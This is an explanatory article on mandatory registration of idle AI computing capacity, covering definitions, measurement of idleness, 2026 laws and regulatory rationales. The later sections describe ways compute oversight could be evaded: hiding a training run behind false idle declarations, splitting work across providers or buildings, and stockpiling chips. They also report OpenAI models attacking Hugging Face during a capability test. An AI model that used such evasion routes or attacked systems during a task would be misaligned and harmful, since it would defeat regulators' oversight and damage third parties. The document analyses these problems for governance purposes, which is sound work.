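# Mandatory registration of idle AI computing capacity

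## What is idle AI compute, and what would it mean to register it?

Idle AI compute is specialised hardware for artificial intelligence that is not running any job. Mandatory registration would require the companies that own or operate such hardware to report the idle part to a public authority, which would keep a standing record of the reports. Governments already collect information about data centres, such as how much electricity they use and how full their racks are, but none appears to keep a compulsory register of idle AI chips.

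### Chips, clusters and the work they do

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor suited to the arithmetic that AI models need. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images. It does thousands of small calculations at once. Operators mount accelerators in servers and stack these in racks in a data centre, a building with high-capacity electricity, cooling and network links.

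A cluster is a group of accelerators connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one task together. Two thousand chips in the same building are not a cluster if they lack such a network. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) puts the clusters behind the most advanced models at thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators as of March 2024.

Those clusters do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates a model. The accelerators process a large body of data, and after each step a program adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce the error. A large training run is one job that occupies a whole cluster for weeks or months. Inference is using the finished model. Every question to a chatbot starts a short calculation, and the company running it can spread millions of these over machines in different places. This difference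 matters when counting unused chips, because Heim and colleagues note that training a large system requires, with the technology of their time, chips in one physical location. A thousand idle accelerators in one cluster could therefore take on work that the same number spread over fifty cities could not.

The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of such operations in a second. FLOP is to FLOP/s as kilometres are to kilometres per hour. (Many official documents write the speed as "FLOPS", which invites confusion.) The most work a group of chips can do is

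number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds.

An Nvidia H100, an accelerator that many researchers use as a yardstick, peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in AI work. A thousand of them therefore peak at about 10^18 FLOP/s, or one exaFLOP/s, and could do at most 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP in a day, though real jobs fall well short of the peak. If the thousand chips stand idle all day, they do no work, but their FLOP/s rating stays the same.

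The Beijing Municipal Government's *名词解释*, a glossary of data-centre terms, equates one exaFLOP/s with about 500,000 mainstream server processors or two million laptops. This is a rough guide to the scale, because a chip does more operations per second when it uses less precise numbers, and the laptop figure may be based on a different precision from the H100 figure.

National totals use the same unit. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) gives China's AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026 as 2,185 exaFLOP/s, up 177 per cent in a year. This figure measures compute capacity, which is what the hardware could do if all of it ran at full speed. An opinion column by Guo (2026), *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱*, puts the share in use at 36.8 per cent, but the meaning of that figure depends on what the column counts as "in use".

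### Who has the chips, and who knows what they are doing

Five parties can be involved in supplying and using AI computing capacity. The chip maker produces and sells the accelerators. The chip owner holds title to them. The data-centre operator runs the building that houses them. The cloud provider rents out computing capacity over a network, and the tenant is the customer that rents it.

The largest technology companies fill several of these roles at once. Google, for example, designs accelerators, owns them, runs data centres, rents out capacity and trains its own models. But each role can also belong to a different organisation. Suppose a chip maker sells 1,000 accelerators to a leasing fund. The fund places them in a hall owned by a data-centre operator, which supplies power, cooling and guards but never logs in to the machines. A cloud provider leases the chips from the fund, installs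 its software and offers them for rent. A biotechnology firm rents all 1,000 for a year, and one weekend it runs nothing on 300 of them while its researchers repair a faulty data set.

The biotechnology firm knows that the chips are idle and why. The cloud provider has billing records and basic technical data about its hardware. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably use this information to tell training from inference and estimate how much compute a job used. The provider could see that 300 chips had gone idle, but not why. The operator sees a dip in electricity use. The fund receives its monthly payment as usual, and the chip maker has an old sales record. A law that required "the company" to report its idle chips could produce several declarations for the same 300 accelerators, or none.

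Disclosure is already difficult in Malaysia, where the government wants data centres to report the restricted chips they hold. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says colocation operators, which house other companies' machines, may know little about who ultimately uses the computing capacity. He also says most operators are bound by confidentiality agreements with their clients.

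Some proposals for international control of AI deliberately separate owning chips from housing them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, would let people and organisations keep their accelerators but require the chips to be housed in monitored facilities. Clusters equivalent to fewer than 1,000 H100 chips would have to move into a manageable number of these sites. The company housing the chips would then often be the one answerable to the authority, and it may not know whether an idle rack is waiting for a customer or a spare part.

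Heim and colleagues instead put the duties on the "compute provider". They define the term broadly enough to cover firms such as Meta that mainly use their own machines, so that no company could avoid the duties by classing its use as internal. That breadth seems necessary for idle capacity, since a company that rents out nothing can still have many idle chips.

### Idle and spare

Idle capacity is the set of accelerators not running a job at the time of measurement, for whatever reason. Spare capacity is the part of idle capacity that could take a new job within a stated time.

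A launderette illustrates the difference between idle and spare capacity. A washing machine that has finished its cycle but still has clothes inside is idle. The empty machine beside it is spare, because the next customer can use it immediately. If the owner of the clothes comes back in ten minutes, the full machine is also spare for anyone willing to wait that long. The definition of spare capacity therefore needs to state a time, because the amount available within one minute and the amount available within one week can be very different, even for the same building on the same day.

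In the invented case, the 300 chips are idle all weekend, but the cloud provider can't treat them as spare because the biotechnology firm has paid for them and may restart its work on Sunday night. They would become spare if the contract let the provider lend them out in the meantime.

UDN's *按量付費 算力銀行 降低中小企業門檻* reports that China's industry ministry has started to explore something close to that, a "compute bank" in which firms would deposit idle computing capacity for others to use and earn money from it. In the same report, Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, describes it as a borrowing and lending business that includes overdrafts. Ying Zhiwei, a vice-president of the chip company Hygon, is more cautious. He argues that idle capacity will be hard to circulate if each firm's hardware is like a separate currency that nobody can exchange. His objection also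 applies to any official count of spare chips. An accelerator is spare only for the jobs that its software, memory and network allow it to run, and a single national total would hide that.

Idle compute is easy to confuse with unused rack space and unused power capacity. Chinese statistics often give a data centre's utilisation rate, which the Beijing glossary defines as the number of racks in use divided by the total number of racks. That rate can be 100 per cent even when every accelerator in the data centre is idle. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, Malaysia wants operators to pay for power capacity they reserve but do not use. An operator may reserve power for chips that have not arrived, in which case that unused power does not correspond to any idle accelerators.

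### What makes a record a register

A register here means a record kept by or for a public authority, to which named parties must report. Each report is called a declaration, and the reporting threshold is the amount of capacity above which a party must make one.

Researchers have described registers of AI hardware in some detail, mostly for international agreements on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which chip owners or data-centre operators would tell a central regulator which chips they own and where the chips are. They would have to update the entry with each sale. A second registry would list data centres, perhaps including ones that have no AI chips but could be converted to hold them. One possible threshold is a power consumption of one megawatt, equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute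 Governance* (2025) starts earlier in the supply chain, with chip makers and their suppliers reporting production volumes, specifications and sales to an international body.

None of these designs needs to record whether a chip is busy, and adding that would change how the register works. A chip changes owners perhaps a few times in its life, but it can switch between busy and idle several times in an hour, so a record that it is idle may be out of date by the time an official reads it. A register of idle capacity would therefore have to use averages over a period, repeated declarations or an automatic data feed.

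*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of devices that could enforce agreed limits on how chips are used, proposes a census of existing AI chips, followed by registration with a low threshold. It argues that the registry would cost little to manage and would make later oversight of the chips much easier. It also argues that coverage could be very high, because relatively few multinational companies hold most of the chips, in a limited number of large data centres, and export rules already require them to keep records. This reasoning is persuasive for recording who holds which chips, but it applies poorly to idleness, because export records don't show whether a chip was running at a given time.

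The census in that proposal is a one-off survey of the state of things at one date. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025) ordered a survey of this kind, telling the city's telecoms, cloud and computing companies to report their chip numbers and rack occupancy, among other things, as of midnight at the end of 31 March 2025. Companies could not, in principle, alter their figures afterwards. In a register the duty continues, so an owner who filed a correct entry can later be in breach for failing to update it.

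Registering chips is different from getting a licence, which is permission to act. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) describes a licensing rule that the US Commerce Department issued in November 2026. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies from China, Russia and certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. A register alone would not restrict what companies do with their chips, so a company that declared 5,000 idle chips could leave them idle. Legislators can also combine the two. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a survey of recent proposals by the law firm King & Spalding, includes a US bill that would create a public registry of advanced AI models, rather than chips, and bar developers from putting a covered model on the market before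 registering it.

Finally, a public disclosure rule requires a company to publish information or supply it for others to publish. A register, by contrast, can be public or confidential. For idle capacity the choice would matter a good deal, because a cloud provider's customers could bargain harder if they knew how many of its machines were idle.

Keeping records is a weaker duty than any of these. Heim and colleagues distinguish it from reporting, and argue that in many cases a compute provider should keep usage data internally and hand it over only when existing law entitles the authorities to it. That would be enough for a government that wanted to know about idle chips only after an incident. Voluntary reporting is weaker still. The Shanghai Data Bureau and Shanghai Communications Administration's *上海市数据局、上海市通信管理局关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026) invited suppliers to connect their computing resources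 to a public platform and report the type and scale of those resources. Firms that join must report, but joining is optional, and those with the most to hide presumably will not join.

### The law at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, no known law, in force or proposed, would require a register of idle AI compute as such. The nearest cases are in the United States, the European Union and China. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 directed companies to report large computing clusters until it was revoked in January 2025. The European Union requires larger data centres to report their energy performance to a database. China has a national registration system, in which Shanghai's computing centres with more than 100 standard racks had to register individually under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025).

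This negative finding cannot be certain, because rules on computing capacity appear in tax bills, export regulations and ministry notices, and legislators introduced many of them in 2026. The US Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner, would make operators submit information on electricity and water use. FastDemocracy's *HR 8488* (2026) tracks a House bill that would require developers of AI data centres to disclose certain information before they build, when no chips have yet been installed that could be idle.

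According to The Straits Times, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, intends to require data centres by law to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs under US export controls that they import. The government expects to put a data-centre bill before Parliament in 2027. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (bdnews24, 2026) reports that the plan is meant to ensure that restricted chips stay in the country for domestic use. Officials might be able to guess from the import and electricity figures that some chips were idle, but operators would not have to report this under the announced plan.

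China is the most uncertain case. Wang and Sun (2026) report in *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作* that in January 2026 the industry ministry ordered automated monitoring of computing resources in all 31 provinces and at key companies by the end of the year. By September, according to China Daily, the ministry was announcing that it had achieved coordinated nationwide monitoring. Its stated aim is to match supply with demand, which seems hard to do without some measure of unused capacity. Neither report lists what data companies must send, so China may already be collecting figures on idle chips under another name.

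## How much AI compute stands idle, and how is it measured?

An order to report idle chips, in China or elsewhere, would produce comparable figures only if it also defined which chips count as idle and what total to divide their number by. Different definitions can give very different idle rates for the same fleet.

### An example fleet

Suppose a cloud provider owns 100,000 accelerators, each with the H100's peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s. It has yet to install 10,000 of them, and another 4,000 are being repaired. The other 86,000 are available, meaning installed and in working order. Tenants rent 70,000 of these, and 56,000 are running a job when usage is measured. Those 56,000 average 40 per cent model FLOP utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that a running AI job uses.

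| State | Chips | Idle? | Spare, and to whom? | Who can observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned, not installed or powered | 10,000 | Yes | To nobody until a site is ready | The owner, from purchase and stock records |
| In repair | 4,000 | Yes | To nobody until the repair is done | The provider; the operator if its staff do the work |
| Installed, unsold | 16,000 | Yes | To any customer whose job fits the chips | The provider |
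| Rented, running nothing | 14,000 | Yes | To the tenant at once; to others only if the contract allows it | The tenant and the provider; the operator sees lower power use |
| Running a job below peak | 56,000 | No | To nobody, unless jobs can share a chip | The tenant in full, the provider in part |

The 16,000 unsold chips make up 16 per cent of the whole fleet. Tenants have rented another 14,000 that they are not using, so 30 per cent of the fleet is available but not running. Adding the uninstalled chips and those in repair brings the total to 44 per cent, the only one of these figures that matches the definition of idle capacity.

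Measuring unused arithmetic instead of idle chips gives a much larger number. At 40 per cent utilisation, 56,000 busy chips do the work of 22,400 at full speed, so 77.6 per cent of the fleet's peak arithmetic goes unused. More than two-fifths of that unused arithmetic belongs to chips that are already busy, so a regulator who read 77.6 per cent as the idle share would greatly overstate how many chips are idle.

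Far fewer chips are spare. A new customer who needs chips within the hour can get at most 16,000. Technicians may return the 4,000 out-of-service chips to use by next month, but the 10,000 uninstalled chips could take a year or more if their building has no power.

Even the starting total of 100,000 depends on what counts as a GPU. A modern GPU package can contain several dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. TechRadar's *1.58-million-staff Amazon will soon have more Nvidia GPUs than employees* reports that Nvidia announced in 2025 that it would count each die of its Rubin generation as one GPU, then went back to counting packages. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, has four dies per package, so a delivery of 25,000 packages could be counted as 25,000 GPUs or 100,000.

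### Chips waiting for power

Uninstalled chips used to be a minor problem caused by delivery schedules, but the problem has grown because companies can now buy chips faster than they can connect buildings to electricity. Singh (2026), in *Explained*, describes "dark GPUs" as chips that a company has bought but can't switch on or fully use because it lacks power, the building is unfinished or the system's design is faulty.

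Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in December 2024 that power, not chip supply, was limiting the company (Fortune, 2024). About a year later, he said he had chips in inventory that he could not plug in. According to Tom's Hardware, he lacked "warm shells", meaning empty data-centre buildings with power and water already in place.

The most detailed case from 2026 concerns Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. International Business Times UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* relays a Business Insider report, based on internal emails, that AWS expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia's GB300 racks under its Early Rack Receipt process, and another $3 billion a month after that. Some of the equipment went to intermediary warehouses because its destination lacked power. Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000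 millones* (2026) adds that some sites had floor space for more racks but no electricity to run them, and that at least one team had no clear way to get incoming racks into data centres. Amazon denied that it lacked an overall deployment plan and said that keeping finished hardware near its destination was good practice.

None of this shows how many chips are idle. Báo Mới's *Amazon mua máy chủ AI hàng tỷ USD* says that the dollar figures are expected receipts, and that no public information gives the number of racks in storage or how long they wait. It also reports that AWS previously took ownership only after the finished racks had reached the data centre. Because Amazon now takes ownership earlier, the number of chips "owned but not installed" would rise even if the same racks would otherwise have waited in a supplier's warehouse.

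Estimates for the whole industry are even weaker. Infobae reports that Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI build-out, estimates that $200 billion to $300 billion of chips could be in storage or without power. He may be right, but no public count exists to check the figure.

Buying chips before a data centre is ready can still be sensible, because a company that waits may lose its place in the queue. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30 to 50 per cent of the AI data centres planned for the United States in 2026 would be late or cancelled. At least 16 gigawatts of capacity was due by the end of that year, but only about 5 gigawatts was under construction. A GB300 rack contains 72 GPUs and can need up to 142 kilowatts, according to International Business Times UK, so 10,000 of these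 GPUs could need about 20 megawatts before cooling.

A chip in a warehouse runs no monitoring software, the data-centre operator has never seen it, and no tenant has noticed its absence. Only the owner's stock records, and perhaps the supplier's, show that it exists.

### Unsold chips and empty rented ones

A company can have idle chips even when it is short of computing capacity. TechRadar reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on the company's July 2026 earnings call that capacity would fall short of demand that year and probably the next. Such a provider may have idle chips in storage and almost nothing to rent. The example fleet's 16,000 unsold chips would probably be a lot for a large American provider in 2026.

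An unsold chip may also be useless to a customer who wants one. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied six months of records from a 155,410-GPU cluster at the Chinese company Alibaba and found several ways idle chips become stranded. A job that takes two GPUs in an eight-GPU server leaves six that can't serve anyone who needs a whole server. GPUs can also be stranded when other jobs have taken all the ordinary processors in the same server.

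Network requirements can reduce the usable supply further. Li and colleagues tested how many 128-GPU jobs the cluster could accept. Its idle Nvidia A100 chips, more than a thousand in total, could take eight such jobs if each job's chips could be anywhere in the cluster, but none if all 128 had to be under one network switch, which gives faster communication.

Customers have become choosier about hardware too. Over 99 per cent of the jobs in the Alibaba records asked for a particular GPU model. *MLaaS in the Wild*, by Weng, Xiao and colleagues, describes an older and much smaller set of records from the same company, in which 6 per cent of jobs did. A provider with 16,000 unsold chips of an unpopular model may struggle to find customers for them at any price.

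As with the biotechnology firm's 300 chips, the provider can see that the 14,000 rented but empty chips are inactive but not why, and it usually can't offer them to anyone else. Some may be held by jobs that never start. In *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, Zhang and Liao (2026) found that more than half of the job records in the Alibaba data had received a place on a machine but never became ready to run. Many of those records cover only a short time, so this doesn't mean that half of the chips were held this way.

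### Four measures of use

The simplest measure is the allocation rate:

allocation rate = chips assigned to a tenant or job ÷ chips available.

For the example fleet, the allocation rate is 70,000 ÷ 86,000, or 81.4 per cent. Dividing by all chips owned would give 70 per cent, so a provider could improve its rate by leaving warehouse stock out of the total. The rate matters most to the provider's finance department, since a tenant generally pays for a reserved chip whether or not the chip is used. It therefore includes the 14,000 chips that tenants have rented but are not using.

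A second formula counts time at work:

running share = chip-hours with a job running ÷ chip-hours available.

If the example fleet stayed as it is for a day, its running share would be 56,000 ÷ 86,000, or 65.1 per cent. Deciding when a job is running is difficult. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity of 756 GPUs in a university cluster every second for 31 days. They distinguished three states. A GPU is in "deep idle" when no program is loaded on it, and in "execution-idle" when a program is loaded but the chip does almost nothing for at least five seconds. All other time is active execution.

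In jobs that lasted two hours or more, the GPUs spent 24 per cent of their time in deep idle, 15 per cent in execution-idle and 61 per cent active. Deep idle time is hard to classify in a register. A job has claimed the GPU but may still be downloading a model, so the scheduler (the software that assigns chips to jobs) would list the chip as busy, while a sensor on the chip would show it as empty. Execution-idle time is more clearly part of a running job, and the definition used here counts such a chip as busy, though unproductive.

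How long a pause must last to count as idle matters as much as the chip's state during it. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026), a proposal for sharing university machines, treats a machine as idle when GPU utilisation stays below 5 per cent for 30 minutes. A chip that works for ten minutes and then pauses for twenty, all day long, would never be idle under this rule, but it would be idle two-thirds of the time under a rule that counted every pause of more than five seconds.

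Model FLOP utilisation applies only to chips that are running a job:

model FLOP utilisation = FLOP the model's calculations require ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s × seconds).

In one hour the example fleet's 56,000 running chips could do at most 56,000 × 10^15 × 3,600, or about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. At 40 per cent of that maximum, they complete about 8 × 10^22 FLOP of the model's work. Around 40 per cent is normal for a large, well-tuned training run, because the chips lose time exchanging results with one another, fetching data and waiting for memory. A well-run job can therefore have a low figure, and even when the figure is high, other chips in the building may have no job.

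The numerator is also hard for outsiders to obtain. A tenant knows its model's design and can calculate how many operations the model needs, while the provider can only estimate the number. Heim and colleagues say that the provider cannot determine more detailed properties of a job, such as the type of training data, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

The last measure uses electricity:

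power ratio = average power drawn ÷ rated power.

Lei and colleagues found that their GPUs consumed 74,491 kilowatt-hours over the month, which was 41.6 per cent of what they would have used running constantly at rated power. This figure cannot be used to work out what share of the chips were idle, because most running jobs draw less than the rated maximum and an inactive chip can still draw a good deal. In one job, the GPU drew about 110 watts while its program was loaded but doing nothing, and about 35 watts after the program had ended. A reading of 110 watts could therefore come from a stalled chip or from one doing light work.

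Metering a building's electricity is an even cruder way to measure idle compute. Nvidia says about 30 per cent of the power entering data centres does not go to AI work, much of it because of cooling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the race to rebuild AI data centers* (2026). The research organisation Epoch AI, whose estimate Singh cites, estimates that GPUs use only about 40 per cent of the electricity in frontier AI data centres at peak operation. Servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and network equipment, which helps explain why the GPU share is lower than the 70 per cent that Nvidia's figure leaves for AI work.

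### How busy are real fleets?

Published figures rarely show how much AI computing capacity is idle, which is what a register would need to record. Most measure how heavily chips are used once they are assigned to a job. The most detailed recent figures from outside China come from universities, where students run short tests and leave sessions open.

*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports several months of monitoring on a university cluster with 319 GPUs in 89 machines. Half of the jobs averaged below 5 per cent utilisation of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that do its calculations, and over 70 per cent used less than a fifth of its memory. These figures give every job the same weight, so a hundred five-minute tests would count for more than a training run that filled the cluster for a week. They also describe running jobs, so these GPUs would fall in the last row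 of the table, among chips that are not idle.

Utilisation may be lower at universities that give each researcher a separate machine. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* puts the typical figure below 30 per cent, although this is an expectation, not a measurement.

Google has published a more careful method for its fleet of Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the accelerators it designs itself. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, multiply three ratios:

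productivity = scheduling goodput × runtime goodput × program goodput.

Scheduling goodput is the share of time in which a job has all the chips it needs at once. If a job needs 2,000 chips and has 1,999, an ordinary allocation rate counts 1,999 chips as in use, but scheduling goodput counts none of them because the job can't run. Runtime goodput is the share of that time in which the job makes progress that it saves. If a run crashes three hours after its last saved copy, it must repeat those hours, and the running share would count them as work both times. Program goodput is the ideal time for the calculation divided by the time it took. If the three ratios were 95, 90 and 50 per cent, multiplying them would show the fleet doing about 43 per cent of what it ideally could.

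Wongpanich and colleagues report scheduling goodput above 95 per cent for jobs of every size at Google. Jobs of different sizes can't each occupy 95 per cent of the same fleet, so the figure presumably describes only the time set aside for jobs of each size. It would also leave out chips waiting for installation, so it doesn't show that fewer than 5 per cent of Google's chips are idle. The study covers only Google's internal jobs and comes mostly from the company's own engineers. Even so, it suggests that a company running its own work on its own chips can keep the gaps between jobs small.

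Wider estimates of GPU utilisation vary widely. Zhang and Liao cite a review in the journal *ACM Computing Surveys* that puts typical utilisation at 25 to 50 per cent in production clusters at companies including Microsoft and Alibaba. They also cite an average of 5 per cent from a Cast AI survey of more than 23,000 clusters. Cast AI sells software for cutting cloud costs, so it has a commercial reason to find waste. A similar caution applies to the claim by Jürgen Hatheier, an executive at the network-equipment company Ciena, in City AM's *Half of AI’s most expensive chips are sitting idle, says tech expert* that GPUs spend half their time waiting for data.

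For comparison, execution-idle periods made up 19.7 per cent of the time that programs were loaded in the university cluster that Lei and colleagues monitored. They excluded pauses of less than five seconds, which Hatheier could be counting. But a chip that waits half a second for data is still running a job, and a headline writer who calls it idle means something different from a regulator looking for spare capacity.

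### Idleness that operators want

Part of the 44 per cent would stay idle even in a perfectly managed fleet, because large training runs need spare chips nearby to replace those that fail. If one chip in 10,000 failed each day, a run on 20,000 chips would lose two a day on average, and each failure could halt the whole run because the chips work in step. Keeping a few hundred chips idle in the same cluster may cost less than the stoppages they prevent.

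Inference needs spare capacity for peaks in demand. Suppose a chatbot needs 10,000 chips at midday, 4,000 before dawn and 7,000 on average. A company that reserves enough for midday will have an average of 30 per cent of its chips idle, however well it forecasts. Li and colleagues found that Alibaba's internal customers reserved extra GPUs for daily peaks, special events and taking over when other machines failed. Lei and colleagues tried concentrating requests on fewer GPUs so that the rest could stay idle for longer. This saved energy, but users would have waited longer for answers.

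Gaps between jobs are partly deliberate too. A job that needs 4,000 chips can't start with 3,500, so a scheduler may keep those 3,500 idle while it waits for the last 500. It could fill them with small jobs, but the large job would then wait longer. Wongpanich and colleagues say that operators may leave some machines underused so that high-priority jobs can start more easily. They also say that pushing hardware to its limits can cause overheating and more failures.

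Operators can use some of this capacity for low-priority jobs that they can stop when a high-priority customer needs the chips. Alibaba offers this arrangement at a discount, and Li and colleagues report that these jobs raised the cluster's allocation rate from 68 to 93 per cent. Chips running such jobs are busy by the definition used here, so a count of idle capacity would omit them. Yet because the jobs can be stopped, these chips are more readily available to high-priority customers than many idle chips are.

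## Why would a regulator want to know about spare capacity?

An operator can start a new job on spare chips without cancelling an old one, so outsiders may see no sign that the job has begun. Most safety arguments for measuring spare capacity build on this. Governments could also use the figure for more ordinary purposes, such as finding chips in a public emergency or deciding whether to subsidise another data centre.

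### An unannounced training run

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Ansari adds that the EU relies on developers' own compute figures, and that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check them. A developer could therefore exceed the threshold without reporting it. The training run would still need thousands of chips for days or weeks, so a regulator that knew where the spare chips were would know some of the places where it could start.

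The length of the run follows from a short calculation:

training time = FLOP required ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s × model FLOP utilisation).

The H100's more exact peak is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 40 per cent utilisation, the example fleet's 16,000 unsold chips would deliver about 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Including the 14,000 chips that tenants have rented but are not using brings the total to 30,000 chips.

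| Chips used | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 (unsold) | 1.8 days | 18 days | 183 days |
| 30,000 (unsold, or rented and running nothing) | 1 day | 10 days | 98 days |
| 86,000 (every available chip) | 8 hours | 3.4 days | 34 days |

The 10^24 column matters because *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above that size. It would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The 16,000 unsold chips could pass the lower limit in under half an hour and the upper one in less than two days. The proposal would also forbid keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

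All these times assume that the chips can work as a single cluster. Suppose instead that the 16,000 chips are split among 20 buildings, with 800 in each. During training, chips usually calculate for a few seconds, then combine their corrections to the model's weights before any of them can continue. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, one set of corrections is 200 gigabytes. A link of 100 gigabits per second between two buildings would take at least 16 seconds to carry it. If each round of calculation took 5 seconds and the chips had to wait for the transfer, they would spend about three-quarters of their time waiting, and the 18-day run would take about 11 weeks.

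Developers can reduce the delay by exchanging corrections less often or compressing them. Ansari counts such distributed training among the main threats to governing AI through compute, partly because software that recognises training from a chip's activity becomes less accurate when the work is split between providers. Scattered chips are still less useful for training than the same number in one cluster, but the difference depends on the training method, so a regulator can't estimate it once and use that figure for years.

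The 14,000 rented chips pose a different problem because their tenants may want them back at any moment. Whenever tenants took chips back, a run would have to restart from its last saved copy. If that happened every two hours and each restart set the run back half an hour, the run would lose a quarter of its time. If it happened every half-hour, the run would make no progress. So ten days is the shortest possible time for 30,000 chips, and the provider would have to break its contracts to achieve it.

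A regulator could use figures on spare capacity to notice when someone starts using a large number of chips. If a provider's idle capacity fell from 16,000 chips to none in a week, officials might ask who had taken them. It would usually be an ordinary customer. A provider that wanted to hide a training run could keep declaring the chips idle, so officials would also need to check the declarations.

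A more direct method is to count the chip-hours each customer uses. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, whether it uses 16,000 chips for 18 days or 1,600 for six months. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim under which cloud providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a regulatory threshold. They would not need to look at the customer's data or code. A customer could still split its work between several providers, each of which would see only a part. Even so, this seems a better way to find large runs on rented chips than tracking idle chips, because it measures the activity the law is about.

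Knowing about idle chips could help more with stockpiles. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that someone could gather chips legally, build a powerful cluster from them and train forbidden models on it. Counting chip-hours would not reveal these chips in advance, because they run no jobs before the forbidden one. They may not count as spare capacity either. The example fleet's 10,000 uninstalled chips can't serve customers today, but with power and a fast network they could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. To guard against stockpiling, a regulator would need to know about all idle chips, including those in warehouses.

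### More copies of a finished model

Idle chips can also run a model that already exists. If one copy of a model needs 8 chips, 16,000 spare chips can run 2,000 more copies, and each copy can usually work on many requests at once. The number of copies affects how much harm a model could do. One AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, can probe a limited number of computer networks in a day, but 2,000 copies can probe far more.

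The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on how one party could confirm what another is doing with AI, lists the size and speed of training and inference compute among the things worth verifying. Laws based on training thresholds don't count inference compute, so a model trained just below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would stay below it however many copies its developer ran.

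Inference doesn't need one large cluster, so the 16,000 chips could be spread across 20 buildings and still run 2,000 copies. But each copy would need eight idle chips in the same server, so idle chips in partly busy servers would not help.

OpenAI restricted its own inference after its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a July 2026 test of the models' abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one by one before letting them resume. No law required this, and neither a training threshold nor a count of training runs would have identified those jobs.

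Spare capacity can be a danger, but it can also be used for safety monitoring. OpenAI now runs automated monitors over its models' activity and estimates that they use computing capacity equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference they monitor, though the proportion varies considerably between jobs. At that rate, 16,000 spare chips could monitor the inference on 80,000 others. A company with no spare chips would have to cancel other work to add the same monitoring.

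### Confirming a pause

Interest in slowing AI development grew quickly in the summer of 2026. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. A day later, the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* put the number of signatories at 1,224 and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

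The signatories wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, but Fortune (2026) noted that they did not ask any company to do so immediately. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes their argument that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two parties would both gain by cooperating but each has a reason to defect. A company would have less reason to fear stopping if it could see that its rivals had stopped too.

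Countries have the same problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Neither government would want to rely on the other's public statements that it had paused.

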